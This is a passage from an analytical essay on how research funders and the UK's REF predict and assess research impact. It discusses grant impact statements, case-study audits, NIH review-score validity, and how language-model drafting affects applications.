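Applicants are certainly using language models. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 abstracts of funded projects for 68 words and phrases that these models overuse. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, their average frequency was 52% higher at NSF, 54% higher at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and 27% higher at NIH. It has recently fallen at NSF and UKRI, but this doesn't necessarily mean that applicants have stopped using AI. Naser points out that newer models may use fewer of these words, and that applicants may have learned to avoid them.

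Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, examined confidential proposals from two large US universities, including rejected ones, as well as all NSF and NIH awards from 2021 to 2025. They used the wording of each abstract to estimate how many of its sentences a language model had altered. When the same researcher used a model more heavily, the project tended to be more like those the agency had recently funded. Among awards, high use corresponded to a position four or five places lower than low use in a ranking of 100 by distinctiveness. The projects themselves seem to have become more like earlier awards, not just their prose, because the distinctiveness of abstracts from 2021 hardly changed when the team had a model rewrite them.

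At NIH, heavier use of a model was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher. Funded projects with heavier use produced about 5% more papers, but not significantly more of the highly cited ones. At NSF, Qian and colleagues found no relationship between model use and either funding or the number of papers. These are correlations, and they might arise if, for example, researchers write their boldest proposals themselves and use a model for the safer ones.

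Job applications provide more direct evidence on how readers react. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for individual projects. It found that employers would pay more for workers who tailored their applications, but only before language models arrived. In the paper's simulation of a market where written applications reveal nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

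Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened when some workers got access to an AI tool for writing cover letters (*Signaling in the Age of AI*). The correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%, and employers gave more attention to work histories.

Grant reviewers may lose less information than those employers did, because impact statements were probably never as informative as a carefully tailored cover letter. But if reviewers react as the employers did, they will rely more on applicants' track records. Easily written forecasts would then push funders towards judging past results even in schemes meant to assess future impact, which is hard on newcomers who have no past results.

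Researchers may also submit more applications when writing them takes less effort. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, up from 4,807 in the previous round, and fewer than one in 20 is likely to succeed. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) mentions AI as one cause, but the council had also widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their doctorate to anyone within ten years of it.

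In September 2026, UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, partly in response to AI. It will interview applicants for some higher-risk awards and test letting its own staff reject applications early. Interviews could restore some of the lost signal. Hale could answer questions about the water companies' engineers without preparation, while her rival would struggle.

### Was the statement meant to be a forecast?

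Defenders of impact statements can reply that the statements didn't need to be accurate, because the UK councils had asked for a plan. On this view, Hale's statement served its purpose if writing it led her to invite the water companies to a workshop, even though the companies then changed nothing.

The councils' guidance supports this reading. It asked about potential benefits, and Chubb notes that interviewees were often too quick to assume that funders wanted evidence of actual ones. An applicant who saw no route to impact, such as a pure mathematician, could in principle use the space to explain why. But the guidance also said that there would be few such exceptions, and someone competing for a grant might well have been afraid to be one. Some of Chubb's interviewees also argued that asking who will benefit, and how, amounts to asking for a prediction.

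The evidence on whether the statements improved anyone's planning is mostly anecdotal. A UK archaeologist told Chubb that academics were lucky to work on whatever they liked, and that thinking about wider benefits and putting measures in place to achieve them was "a minor tax". Others described the exercise as empty. A psychologist said he could write something nebulous but would only be going through the motions. An Australian languages professor worried that people would add activities they didn't believe in, and that this would weaken their projects. The people who found the question natural were mostly those who already worked with outside users. This is discouraging for the argument that the statements improve planning, because they were supposed to change the behaviour of everyone else.

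A better test would compare what researchers did with and without the requirement. The UK councils dropped the statement in 2020, so one could check whether later grantees held fewer workshops or formed fewer partnerships. But the pandemic began that spring and stopped most workshops. UKRI also still expected applicants to address impact elsewhere in the proposal, as Kidd and colleagues explain.

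Even if the statements did prompt planning, using them to help choose whom to fund conflicts with that purpose. When a panel considers a plan in its funding decision, applicants have a reason to write what the panel wants to read. And if the value lies in the thinking behind the writing, applicants who leave the writing to a language model may get none of it. A funder who mainly wants researchers to plan could ask for the plan after awarding the grant, when researchers have much less to gain from exaggerating.

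## How predictions compare with what happened

Few researchers have compared impact statements with actual outcomes, partly because benefits take a long time to appear. Their studies give very different impressions of the forecasts' accuracy, largely because they tracked different sets of projects.

### Looking back from documented successes

Yaqub, Malkov and Siepel (2023), in *How unpredictable is research impact?*, compared accounts of the same research written before and after it was funded. They traced the research in REF impact case studies back to the successful funding applications, which produced 2,194 pairs of one case study and one grant. The same case study or grant can appear in several pairs, so 2,194 is not the number of case studies or grants.

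Impact case studies are hard to link to the grants that funded the research. The project *Understanding the funding characteristics of research impact* tried to do this automatically for the 2014 case studies, by looking for publications that appeared both in a case study and in Researchfish, the grantees' online log. This linked only 21% of the public case studies to a specific grant. The team then read a random sample of 100 unlinked case studies and found only seven with no identifiable grant. On those figures, about 94% of the case studies came from grant-funded research, and the automatic search missed most of the links.

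Yaqub and colleagues compared the topic of the impact with the funder's remit for all 2,194 of their pairs. Remits are broad, so this could detect only large departures, such as a medical grant that ended up helping museums. For 209 of the pairs, they also compared the benefits described in the application with those in the case study, and found that the two were aligned in 76%. If the 209 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

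Research Impact Canada's *How unpredictable is research impact?*, a summary for university staff who help researchers put findings to use, reports that the topic matched at least to some extent in 84% of pairs, and the stakeholders (the people or organisations involved) in 88%. The overall figure is lower than either, as one would expect if a pair had to match on both. An exact match, the strictest grade for topic, meant that the technology or research output predicted in the application was the same one that later appeared in the case study.

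Hale's project shows how much the result depends on what counts as a match. Her application named water companies, but the case study describes hospitals. A coder would probably call the topic a partial match, since both documents are about bacteria in water pipes. The stakeholders match only if the coder counts both water companies and hospitals as "organisations that run water systems".

The match rate also varied by funder. A second post from Research Impact Canada gives 61% for the arts and humanities council, 39% for the science facilities council, 36% for the economic and social council and 27% for life sciences. The post doesn't make clear what these percentages measure. All four are well below 76%, so they probably refer to a stricter match, and the ranking of the funders is more informative than the percentages themselves.

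Arts researchers predicted their impact best and life scientists worst. One possible reason is co-production, or doing the research jointly with the people who will use it. It featured in 54% of the 209 pairs overall, 61% of those from the arts and humanities council and 22% of those from the science facilities council. A historian who has already agreed an exhibition with a museum can name the beneficiary in her application with more confidence than a biologist studying how a protein folds usually can.

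Yaqub and colleagues suggest that co-production helps to align what researchers plan with what stakeholders want. The evidence is a correlation, and researchers may also be more likely to find partners when their work is already close to being used. Either way, it is probably better for funders to ask applicants which organisation has agreed to work with them, and on what, than to ask who might benefit. The answer involves less guesswork, and the funder can check it by phoning the organisation.

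### Why 76% is not the share of promises kept

Research Impact Canada concluded that researchers are wrong to complain that impact is impossible to predict. Many applicants in the study did foresee roughly what happened, which refutes the extreme version of that complaint. But a funder can't tell from the study how much to believe the next application.

Suppose 1,000 grant applications all promise impact, and all get funded. Ten years later, universities have written case studies about 100 of them, and in 76 of those the impact resembles the original promise. There are two percentages one could calculate:

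P(promise matched | case study exists) = 76 / 100 = 76%

P(case study exists and matches | impact promised) = 76 / 1,000 = 7.6%

Yaqub and colleagues measured the first. A funder reading applications would like to know something closer to the second, because it doesn't yet know which projects will end up in a case study. The 76% would be the same whether the 100 case studies came from 200 grants or 10,000.

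The 7.6% would also be a misleading measure of how many promises were kept, because a missing case study doesn't prove that there was no impact. A department with 20 good examples and a quota of six leaves out 14. Other benefits go unrecorded because a company won't confirm them in writing or they arrive after the REF's deadline. In the invented example, the 900 grants without a case study might all have led to the promised impact, or none might have, so the share of promises kept could be anything from 7.6% to 97.6%.

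The study may also overstate how predictable the successes were. In the preprint of the paper, Yaqub, Malkov and Siepel (2022) warned that their result was "conditional on REF-inclusion" and that the REF might leave out unpredicted and indirect impacts. This seems plausible. If a benefit comes from a planned partnership, the partner knows the researcher and can write a supporting letter, but if an engineer reads a paper and never contacts its author, the university may not find out about the benefit.

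For example, suppose 200 projects had an impact, and the applicants had foreseen it in half of them. If universities write case studies on 76 of the 100 foreseen impacts and 24 of the 100 unforeseen ones, 76% of the case studies will match their applications, even though the true figure is 50%. The preprint adds that this selection could get worse as impact counts for more in the REF, presumably because universities will take fewer risks with cases that are hard to demonstrate.

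The 76% match rate also needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. An application that mentions patients, doctors, policymakers and the public will match almost any medical case study. One could test for this by having coders compare each case study with an unrelated application from the same field. If 20% of these unrelated pairs matched, the applications would contain a lot of information about what happened later, but if 65% did, most of the agreement would come from vague wording.

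The applications may also differ from the impact statements that Chubb's interviewees described. Fast Track Impact (2016), a training company for researchers, collected planning documents behind successful case studies from the 2014 REF. Most of the case studies came from grants whose applications predated Pathways to Impact, so researchers sent other parts of the application or separate plans instead. Yaqub and colleagues released their preprint in March 2022, before the results of the 2021 exercise, so their case studies were probably from 2014 too. If so, many of the forecasts came from applicants who did not have to fill two pages with potential benefits and so had less reason to exaggerate than later applicants. They may have mentioned a benefit only when they had one in mind.

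Yaqub seems to have regarded the question of whether funders can target research as still open. In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) called it "one of the central unresolved questions of science policy".

### Following projects from the start

A study that begins with every funded project, or a random sample of them, avoids the REF's selection of successes. For *Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology*, Watts, George and Levey (2015) randomly sampled confidential proposals from 2000 to 2010, 158 funded and 158 rejected. They compared the funded proposals with the grantees' latest annual or final reports.

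The comparison covered five kinds of activity in proposals and reports: teaching, sharing research beyond journals, building infrastructure or collaborations, benefiting society more directly, and increasing participation by underrepresented groups. Each kind counted only once per document, even if the document gave several examples. By this count, the 158 proposals included 534 activities and the reports included 506. Based on these totals alone, grantees appear to have done nearly everything they promised.

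But within those totals, the results varied widely by type of impact. Grantees reported about 12% more sharing of research than they had proposed, and about 6% more infrastructure. In contrast, 82 grantees had proposed to increase participation by underrepresented groups, but only 39 reported doing so, and four of those had not proposed it. So only 35 of the 82 who proposed it, or 43%, reported doing it.

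If we treat each of the 82 promises as a forecast of 100%, the applicants' Brier score is 0.57. Forecasting 43% for every promise, without reading any of the proposals, would have scored much better, at 0.24. This comparison is a little unfair to the applicants, because a promise to try something isn't a claim that it will certainly happen. But it does show how much a reader could gain from knowing how often similar promises had been kept.

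Watts and colleagues think much of the shortfall came from good intentions and poor planning. For instance, a researcher might sincerely offer summer fieldwork to students who need to spend the summer earning money. The success of such a promise depends on other people's decisions. Teaching is easier to deliver because most academics already do it.

According to Watts and colleagues, before NSF revised its guidance in 2013, applicants often treated the five kinds of activity as a checklist and proposed as many as possible, sometimes without being able to carry them out. They had a small reason to do so, since funded proposals contained 10% more of these activities than rejected ones (534 against 485). The exception was activities in the "society" category, which were 17% less common in funded proposals.

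Some of the missing activities probably did take place. NSF did not explicitly require grantees to report the results of promised activities until 2013, and Watts and colleagues think many left things out because they didn't realise NSF cared. But if underreporting were the only cause, the other kinds of activity should show similar gaps. A bigger limitation is that the study counted activities rather than benefits. The data could show whether a grantee ran a training session for a government agency, but not whether the agency then did anything differently.

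*Assessing the Outputs, Outcomes, and Impacts of Science Communication* (Volk, 2024) looked for benefits from all 128 science communication projects that the Swiss National Science Foundation had funded since 2012 and that had finished by May 2022. The projects were mostly exhibitions, workshops and websites, with grants of up to 200,000 francs. Two coders read each project's application and final report, more than 5,000 pages in all, and counted an impact only if it was substantial and lasting.

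Nearly a third of the applications had promised a long-term impact, but only 20 of the 128 final reports (15.6%) described one. Half of those 20 reported an impact on science, such as a useful collection of data, rather than on the public. Grantees had more control over their own activities, but 31% hadn't carried out everything they planned, mostly because of the pandemic.

So at most about half of the promises of long-term impact had come true by the time of the final report. The real share could be lower, because some of the 20 projects that reported an impact might not have promised one. This also affects whether the promises were any use for choosing between projects. Suppose, for simplicity, that 40 projects promised a long-term impact and 88 didn't:

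| Invented split of the 20 projects reporting an impact | Rate among the 40 that promised one | Rate among the 88 that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 15 had promised it, 5 had not | 38% | 6% |
| 6 had promised it, 14 had not | 15% | 16% |

In the first row, most promised impacts don't happen, but a project with a promise is still more than six times as likely to have an impact as one without, so a funder should pay attention to such promises. In the second row, a promise makes impact no more or less likely. Volk's overall figures are consistent with both rows.

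The final reports contain errors in both directions. Grants lasted three years at most, so the reports came too early for many long-term effects, but grantees were also describing their own success to the organisation that had paid them. Almost all called their projects successful, though nearly a third had not evaluated them and only 9% had measured their audiences before and after. Outreach projects also differ from research because their whole purpose is to affect people outside academia, so their applicants should, if anything, be better than most at predicting such effects.

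A longer follow-up can give a more favourable picture. *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research* traced the effects of 29 grants for research on the heart and circulation. All 14 clinical projects and nine of the 15 basic biology projects led to some benefit outside academia. This share, 23 out of 29, is far higher than in the Swiss study, but "some benefit" is a much easier standard to meet than a benefit good enough for a REF case study. The clinical projects' average rating for informing policy and new products was about twice that of the basic ones, though the gap may narrow with time because basic research usually takes longer to be used.

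Based on these results, a funder that knew only whether a project was clinical or basic could have made a useful prediction about its wider benefits. This suggests that an applicant's impact statement is worth reading only if it improves on that prediction. A study that mixed clinical and basic projects could make applicants seem good at forecasting when they had only described what kind of research they do.

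### Can reviewers pick the best projects?

Funders don't have to rely on applicants' claims, because they also have reviewers. The largest body of evidence on reviewers' predictions comes from NIH, where committees of scientists score each application. NIH converts the score to a percentile, and lower is better, so an application at the 5th percentile is among the best 5% the committee has seen.

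Among more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, those with better review scores tended to produce better results. When applicants had similar track records in the same field and year, a score about ten points worse predicted 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. Reviewers were therefore learning something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs. Of these measures, patents are the closest to a benefit outside academia.

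In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) re-analysed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They argued that the original sample included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today, so they kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations.

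They also compared random pairs of grants, one from the more cited half and one from the less cited half. The more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If NIH had used the scores to cut the group by half, a grant from the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of being kept. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

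The two analyses are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, grants that scored ten points better received about 96 more citations on average, a large difference, but the citations of individual grants varied around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 600. A funder that followed the scores would therefore get more citations over thousands of grants than one that ignored them, but the scores are almost useless for choosing between two good proposals.

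Restriction of range is a statistical objection to judging reviewers this way. A selection test looks worse than it is if one studies only the people who passed it. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, give an example from pilot training. Scores on a screening test had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, but among the 13% of applicants with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18. The test was useful mainly for keeping out people who would have failed, and those who remained were too similar for it to rank them well.

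Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 NIH grant applications from 2007 and 2008. Of these, 17% won funding, and 97% of the winners were at the 30th percentile or better. Nobody knows what the other applicants would have achieved with the money. Reviewers might be excellent at rejecting hopeless proposals, but a study of funded grants would not show it.

Lindner and Nakamura, who both worked at the NIH centre that runs most of these reviews, had further objections. About 15% of the funded applications had won money ahead of others with better scores because NIH staff saw merit in them. Staff also negotiated changes to projects before funding them, and made larger cuts to the budgets and durations of those with worse scores. A project with a poor score could therefore do well because staff had picked an unusually good one, or because the applicant had fixed the faults that reviewers pointed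 out. Lindner and Nakamura also rejected citations as a measure of a project's value, since scientists often cite a paper because it supports an argument, whether or not the paper is sound.

*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* argues that better scores could reasonably be expected to go with more citations even among funded applications, and that grants funded despite poor scores strengthen the test by widening the range of scores. Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, which covered 227 funded applications, those with better scores later received more citations, though with wide variation. Panel scores for Hungary's Momentum grants had almost no correlation with later publications, according to *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders*.

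Restriction of range is a good reason not to dismiss peer review as a whole, and Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones over the full range of scores. But it is a weaker defense of how funders use those scores. When funders can support only one application in ten, the hard decisions are between proposals at, say, the 8th and 14th percentiles, where scores barely predict citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20% and let NIH choose among them at random or according to its priorities.

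These findings are discouraging for impact statements. NIH's reviewers were experts reading detailed scientific plans, and these studies mostly measured papers and citations, which follow fairly directly from the research. It is surely harder to predict whether a hospital engineer will come across one of Hale's papers and act on it. A panel that can't rank good proposals by their future citations probably can't rank them by their future effect on hospital infections either, though it may still be able to recognise a project that has no realistic route to any benefit.

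Lindner and Nakamura point out that a proper test would have to include funded projects chosen at random from all applications, including those with poor scores. A funder could set aside a small part of its budget for a lottery among the proposals it would otherwise reject, which would also satisfy Chen and colleagues' condition for honest forecasts. It would need to ask for forecasts as probabilities before the draw and have someone other than the grantees find out what happened. Some money would go to projects that reviewers expected to fail, and for research like Hale's the first useful results might take eight years.

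## What universities wrote when asked to demonstrate impact

Hale's university writes its case study after the eight years are over. It can count the hospitals' infections and ask the engineer which of her papers he read, so the case study starts from much better information than her application did. But some of that information is lost before a panel decides on a grade.

### Choosing the cases

Universities submitted 6,975 case studies in 2014 and 6,781 in 2021. These leave out failed projects and most ordinary successes. In *Hyping the REF*, Hyland and Jiang (2023) agree with Sivertsen and Meijer's earlier argument that this kind of assessment rewards extraordinary impact and plays down everyday impact. Suppose one of Hale's colleagues advises 200 small plumbing firms, and each saves £5,000 a year as a result. The total is £1 million a year, but the university will probably submit something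 else, because no single firm makes a good story and collecting 200 letters would take months.

Universities may also choose case studies partly by how well they read. Before the 2014 exercise, Cardiff University held a rehearsal in which senior academics graded drafts. Watermeyer and Hedgecoe studied the rehearsal and found that the drafts that best "sold" their impact got the highest marks. A university could therefore drop a dull draft about a large benefit before any REF panel saw it.

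But the search for cases produces information that nobody would otherwise have. Without the REF, the university would have had little reason to contact the hospital engineer. Hyland and Jiang (2026), in *Stance in REF submissions*, point out that researchers now have to think about collecting evidence from an early stage of each project. Impact statements did not push researchers to do this.

### What the audits found

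For the 2021 exercise, the REF team planned to require universities to upload supporting evidence with each case study, but made this optional because of the pandemic. About 85% of case studies came with evidence anyway, according to REF 2021's *Research Excellence Framework 2021* (2023), the director's report on the exercise.

Panels could ask for an audit of any case study they had doubts about. The team then added a random sample to bring the total checked to around 5% of each university's case studies. REF 2021's *Index of revisions to the 'Audit Guidance' (2019/04)* (2020), which accompanies the rules for these audits, shows that auditors could read the documents or contact the beneficiaries directly. Auditors used the evidence only to verify claims, so if the hospitals' letter mentioned a benefit that the university had left out, that benefit could not raise the grade.

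The random sample covered 213 case studies from 111 universities. Auditors found information that they could not verify or that needed correcting in four case studies (1.9%). Panels raised another 172 queries, most often because the university had not supplied its evidence in advance. These queries led to 65 changes, mainly to add the missing files. The audit team had also supplemented panel queries with a random sample in 2014, but it had to ask for evidence more often then because universities did not send it with their submissions.

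With only 213 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%. It could also be somewhat higher across all case studies, because the random sample left out universities where panels' queries had already covered 5% of the cases. Still, few universities seem to have made claims their own sources didn't support.

This check is less reassuring than it sounds because the university chooses the sources. A hospital manager who likes Hale may sign a letter that gives her too much credit, and an auditor would then find that the letter supports the case study.

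The penalty was also mild. The earlier example, in which an honest account of twelve hospitals was worth £100,000 and a false account of forty £400,000, assumed that a discovered lie would leave the whole case unclassified. Under the 2021 rules, that happened only if auditors could not confirm that the case was eligible. If they could not confirm a particular claim, the panel simply disregarded it. So a university caught inventing 28 hospitals might still be graded on the twelve real ones and get its £100,000. If d is the chance of detection, its expected gain from lying would be

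(1 − d) × £300,000

which is positive unless detection is certain. The grading rules alone therefore gave universities no reason to be truthful. If nearly all of them were, the reason must lie elsewhere, perhaps in conscience, or in the fact that the head of each university was accountable for the accuracy of its submission. The forthcoming audit guidance for REF 2029 could add a real penalty by marking down any case that contains a seriously false claim.

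### How much of the benefit came from the research

The hospitals' records can show that infections fell, but not that Hale's paper was the reason. Khazragui and Hudson (2015), in *Measuring the benefits of University Research*, set out what a full answer would require. In simplified notation, their formula for total impact is

TI = Σ α × B × d(time) × d(place)

The sum covers every kind of benefit, every year and every place. B is the net benefit compared with what would have happened without the research. α is the share of B due to the research rather than to the people who used it. The last two terms discount benefits that come later or go to countries the funder cares less about.

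Suppose the twelve hospitals used to have 120 infections a year and now have 80. The university reports 40 fewer. But suppose a national safety campaign would have prevented 20 of those anyway, so B is 20. The engineer also had to design the heating routine and persuade eleven other hospitals to adopt it. If he deserves half the credit, Hale's research prevented ten infections a year. The hospitals' letter is equally consistent with 40 and ten.

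The share α is particularly hard to determine. If the infections would have continued without the paper and also without the engineer, then each was necessary for the whole benefit, and no measurement can settle how to divide the credit. The REF avoids the problem by requiring only a "distinct and material" contribution, so two universities whose findings were both necessary could each pass. This is reasonable for grading them separately, but anyone who added up the benefits in all the case studies would count some twice.

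Khazragui and Hudson then looked at 26 case studies from a pilot exercise in 2010, all of which expert panels had rated as excellent. None of them put an overall monetary value on the impact or compared it with the cost of the research. The two economists' comments on individual cases show how varied the problems were:

| Research | Claimed benefit | Khazragui and Hudson's comment |
|---|---|---|
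| Diabetes in newborns (Exeter and Plymouth) | More than 400 patients worldwide changed treatment | Not a very large number |
| Arthritis drugs (Imperial College London) | Revenue and better health; sales of $9 billion in 2006 | Health benefits not really quantified |
| Undersea sediments (Leeds) | Revenue, and help for oil companies | Hard to separate research from consultancy |
| Astronomy (Liverpool John Moores) | A tourist attraction called Spaceport | Difficult to see how the research relates to it |
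| Poetry (Queen Mary) | Better public understanding, largely through a radio show | Difficult to link the research to the show |

Some case studies claimed benefits that had not happened yet. Oxford's case study on strokes cited an expectation of preventing about 10,000 a year. An Imperial case study described a company that the university had set up to develop an obesity drug. The company had sold for about $30 million, with up to $120 million more to follow, but the health benefits were only potential. Pfizer stopped developing the drug in 2012, according to reports that Khazragui and Hudson cite. Even a scheme that assesses impact afterwards can therefore include forecasts, although the REF's current rules exclude benefits that haven't occurred by the deadline.

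Khazragui and Hudson also object that the case studies seem to assume nobody else would have done the research. If a rival group would have published Hale's finding a year later, she brought the benefit forward by one year, which is worth far less than the benefit itself.

In the universities' defence, these were trial submissions, written before the final rules existed, and the data for a proper calculation rarely exist. Khazragui and Hudson accept this, and say a simple narrative may be enough to give a rough idea of a university's impact, but not to show that research pays for itself. To show that, they want funders to follow every project for at least a decade, which would also reveal the failures.

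In one of the 26 case studies, researchers at the University of Ulster were more open about doubt. They had studied a reform of public administration in Northern Ireland, and they stressed that it would always be difficult to prove that research had caused a change in policy. They still got an excellent rating, so admitting doubt did not always prevent a high score.

### Long causal chains

The Ulster researchers' difficulty is common outside the sciences. In *The credibility of research impact statements* (2021), Bonaccorsi, Melluso and colleagues used software that analyses whole sentences to compare REF reports in medicine and engineering with those in the social sciences and humanities. The two groups built their causal claims in similar ways, but the social sciences and humanities involved more actors, such as officials, charities and political parties. Bonaccorsi's blog post on the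 work, *Causality and complexity in impact statements* (2021), reports 41,248 mentions of such actors in the social sciences and humanities, against 27,585 in medicine and engineering.

Bonaccorsi argues that this makes the claims less credible, because a reader can object at every step. If a reader is 90% sure of each link, and the links are independent, she should be 73% sure of a chain of three links and only 53% sure of a chain of six. A sociologist who wants credit for a new immigration law might have to trace her influence through campaigners, public opinion, a political party and a parliamentary committee, and the law might have passed without her.

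But the number of actors is an imperfect measure of a chain's length. The eleven hospitals that copied the first one add eleven actors to Hale's case study without lengthening the chain, and they make the story more believable because the same thing happened repeatedly. Bonaccorsi and his co-authors also derived their standard of credibility from theories of historical explanation rather than from how panels reacted.

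Bonaccorsi thinks it is wrong to ask every discipline to demonstrate impact in the same way. One reply is that REF panels cover particular subjects, so sociologists don't usually compete with engineers. Another is that readers should be less sure of an impact claim that depends on a longer chain of causes. But a funder would be mistaken to conclude that sociology has less impact just because its impact is harder to prove.

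### What the high-scoring cases had in common

The REF publishes the grades for each submission, not for each case study. But if all the impact in a submission was graded 4*, then every case study in it must have been a 4*. By this reasoning one can identify 124 top-scoring case studies from 2014, along with 93 from the same range of subjects that must have scored 1* or 2*. A close reading of 85 high-scoring and 90 low-scoring cases, most of them from these two groups, gives the following results:

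| Feature of the case study | High-scoring | Low-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Names who benefited, with evidence of reach and significance | 84% | 32% |
| Clearly links the research to the claimed impact | 97% | 50% |
| Has generally high-quality supporting evidence | 82% | 7% |
| Uses inappropriate adjectives to describe the impact | 20% | 38% |

These differences suggest that panels mostly rewarded what they were supposed to reward. Low-scoring case studies tended to describe activities such as events and publications rather than what changed as a result. Hale's university would have made the same mistake if it had written about her workshop for the water companies. That workshop was suitable for a grant application, so the REF marks down some of the material that impact statements invited.

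Panels also seem to have noticed weak causal claims. In one low-scoring case, the authors took credit for a large corporation's product because it resembled their prototype, without evidence that the company had used their work. In another, the authors claimed a worldwide economic impact of billions of pounds based on the research team's own unpublished report.

High-scoring case studies also made causal connections more explicit than low-scoring ones, with words such as "because" and "so", and expressed less uncertainty. In the social sciences, arts and humanities, they were also easier to read. A sceptic could conclude that panels reward confident writing, so that an author who honestly writes that a paper "may have contributed" to a change scores lower than one who writes that it "resulted in" the change.

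The evidence can't settle this, because a clear and well-documented benefit is easier to write about clearly and confidently. The sample is also only about 3% of the case studies submitted in 2014. Its top-scoring cases come from departments where everything got the highest grade, and those departments may have had the most help with writing. If the people who rated the evidence knew which cases had scored well, hindsight bias could have widened the gaps. The comparison also leaves out cases graded 3*, so it doesn't show whether panels were good at separating outstanding cases from very good ones.

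The case studies contain plenty of promotional language. Using a list of about 400 promotional terms, Hyland and Jiang found 2.11 per 100 words in 800 case studies from 2014, against 1.55 in research articles. Chemists and physicists used the most (about 2.5) and social work researchers the least (1.7). Hyland and Jiang suggest that researchers in abstract fields have to work harder to persuade panels that their work is useful, which fits with what Chubb's interviewees said about grant applications. We can't tell from these figures whether case studies contain more hype than grant applications, because the studies of applications counted a much shorter list of words.

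Hyland and Jiang's later study of the 6,361 public case studies from 2021 also found a good deal of caution. In applied sciences such as medicine and engineering, case studies had 4.5 hedges (such as "may" or "likely") and 3.5 boosters (such as "clearly") per 1,000 words. Counts like these are a rough guide at best. One of the study's examples of a hedge is a statement that "it is possible to evaluate" a country's progress towards the UN's development goals, but the people who wrote it were announcing an achievement, not expressing doubt.

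Anyone can now use a language model to write in a clear, confident style. This should do less damage to case studies than to grant applications, because a university that says twelve hospitals used its research still needs those hospitals to confirm it. Language models could even make the REF fairer, since many universities already pay specialist staff to help write their case studies and others can't afford to. The danger is that a model inserts a plausible but false detail, such as an invented figure, into a case study that no auditor checks.

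Using a model to grade case studies would be riskier. The model would learn which wording tends to go with high grades, but its only information about what happened at the hospitals would be the university's own account. It would also be hard to test. The REF doesn't publish grades for most individual case studies, so a tester would have to compare the model's grades with each department's average, and could infer little from an average over six cases about which ones the panel preferred.

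### How panels settled on a grade

In 2021, panels judged 50% of case studies to be outstanding (4*) and 38% to have very considerable impact (3*), according to Hyland and Jiang, leaving only 12% for all the lower grades. Two case studies picked at random would have a 40% chance of sharing a grade, usually 4*. One might describe a treatment that saved thousands of lives and the other a successful museum, and you could not tell from the grades which mattered more.

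With grades this high, the boundary between 3* and 4* matters a lot, because funding quadruples there. The official definitions don't specify how much better than "very considerable" an impact must be to count as "outstanding", so panels have to decide for themselves.

Gemma Derrick interviewed panellists from the 2014 exercise for *The Evaluators' Eye* (2018) and argued that the scores depended heavily on who was on the panel and how its members worked together. Few of the panellists had assessed impact before. She found that many relied on signs of scientific excellence, which they were used to judging, and that their discussions could resemble groupthink. Watermeyer and Chubb heard similar things in their own interviews. One panellist told them that "the panel had quite an influence on the criteria", and they also heard an admission that panels were more likely to overlook intangible evidence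 than concrete evidence.

Other panellists were more positive. Those Watermeyer (2020) interviewed described growing confidence, good relations between academics and research users, and a sense of shared responsibility. They said the official criteria helped, as did a "calibration" process to align the panel's marking standards. The research institute RAND Europe evaluated the 2014 process for the funding bodies (summarised in Manville, Guthrie and colleagues (2015), *Assessing impact submissions for REF 2014*). The panels thought they had been able to assess impact in a fair, reliable and robust way, according to Wired-Gov's *University research has wide and varied benefits*.

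These accounts can be reconciled. Panellists who discuss a few cases until they agree on a standard will grade more consistently and feel more confident, whether or not the standard is good. If the loudest member of Hale's panel thinks that nothing confined to twelve hospitals can be outstanding, the panel may end up applying that rule consistently to every medical case. Giving the same case studies to two panels that never meet would be a better test than asking panellists. If the panels often disagreed about which cases deserved 4*, the grade would depend too much on the panel.

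Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports only the conclusion that REF panels can probably tell strong case studies from weak ones, as the comparison of high and low scorers suggests. It is much less clear whether they can rank the good ones. NIH's reviewers struggled to rank good applications, although they had the harder task of judging research that nobody had done yet.

### Harm, and who could point it out

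The REF's definition of impact includes reducing or preventing harm, but universities have no reason to report harm that their own research caused. Derrick and colleagues named this kind of effect "grimpact" in 2018. The best-known example is probably Andrew Wakefield's discredited 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism. It frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children, an effect with enormous reach and considerable significance that no university would submit.

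Universities can leave smaller harms out of a successful case study. Suppose the hot water in the pipes scalded two patients in the first year, before the hospitals put up warning signs. Hale's university could omit this, and every sentence in its case study would still be true. The omission matters to anyone who wants to know the net benefit. Grant forms are no better, since funders also use them to ask about benefits, but the REF could fix the problem more easily. It could require universities to ask everyone who writes a supporting letter whether anything went wrong.

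The main reply to these criticisms is that universities make their claims in public. Anyone can read 6,361 of the 6,781 case studies from 2021, while funders keep most grant applications confidential. Khazragui and Hudson, Bonaccorsi, and Hyland and Jiang could criticise case studies because universities' submissions were public. An author who knows that competitors and former partners may read her claims has more reason to be careful than most grant applicants do.

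The strength of that reason depends on whether anyone checks. Most of the outside research on case studies has examined their wording, which academics can do from a desk, rather than whether the events took place as described. Some of the supporting evidence is also confidential. But some people are still in a position to object. A nurse who remembers that her hospital was already heating its pipes a year before Hale's paper came out could show that the case study is wrong, whereas nobody could have shown in 2018 that Hale's application was wrong.

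## Which research each design encourages

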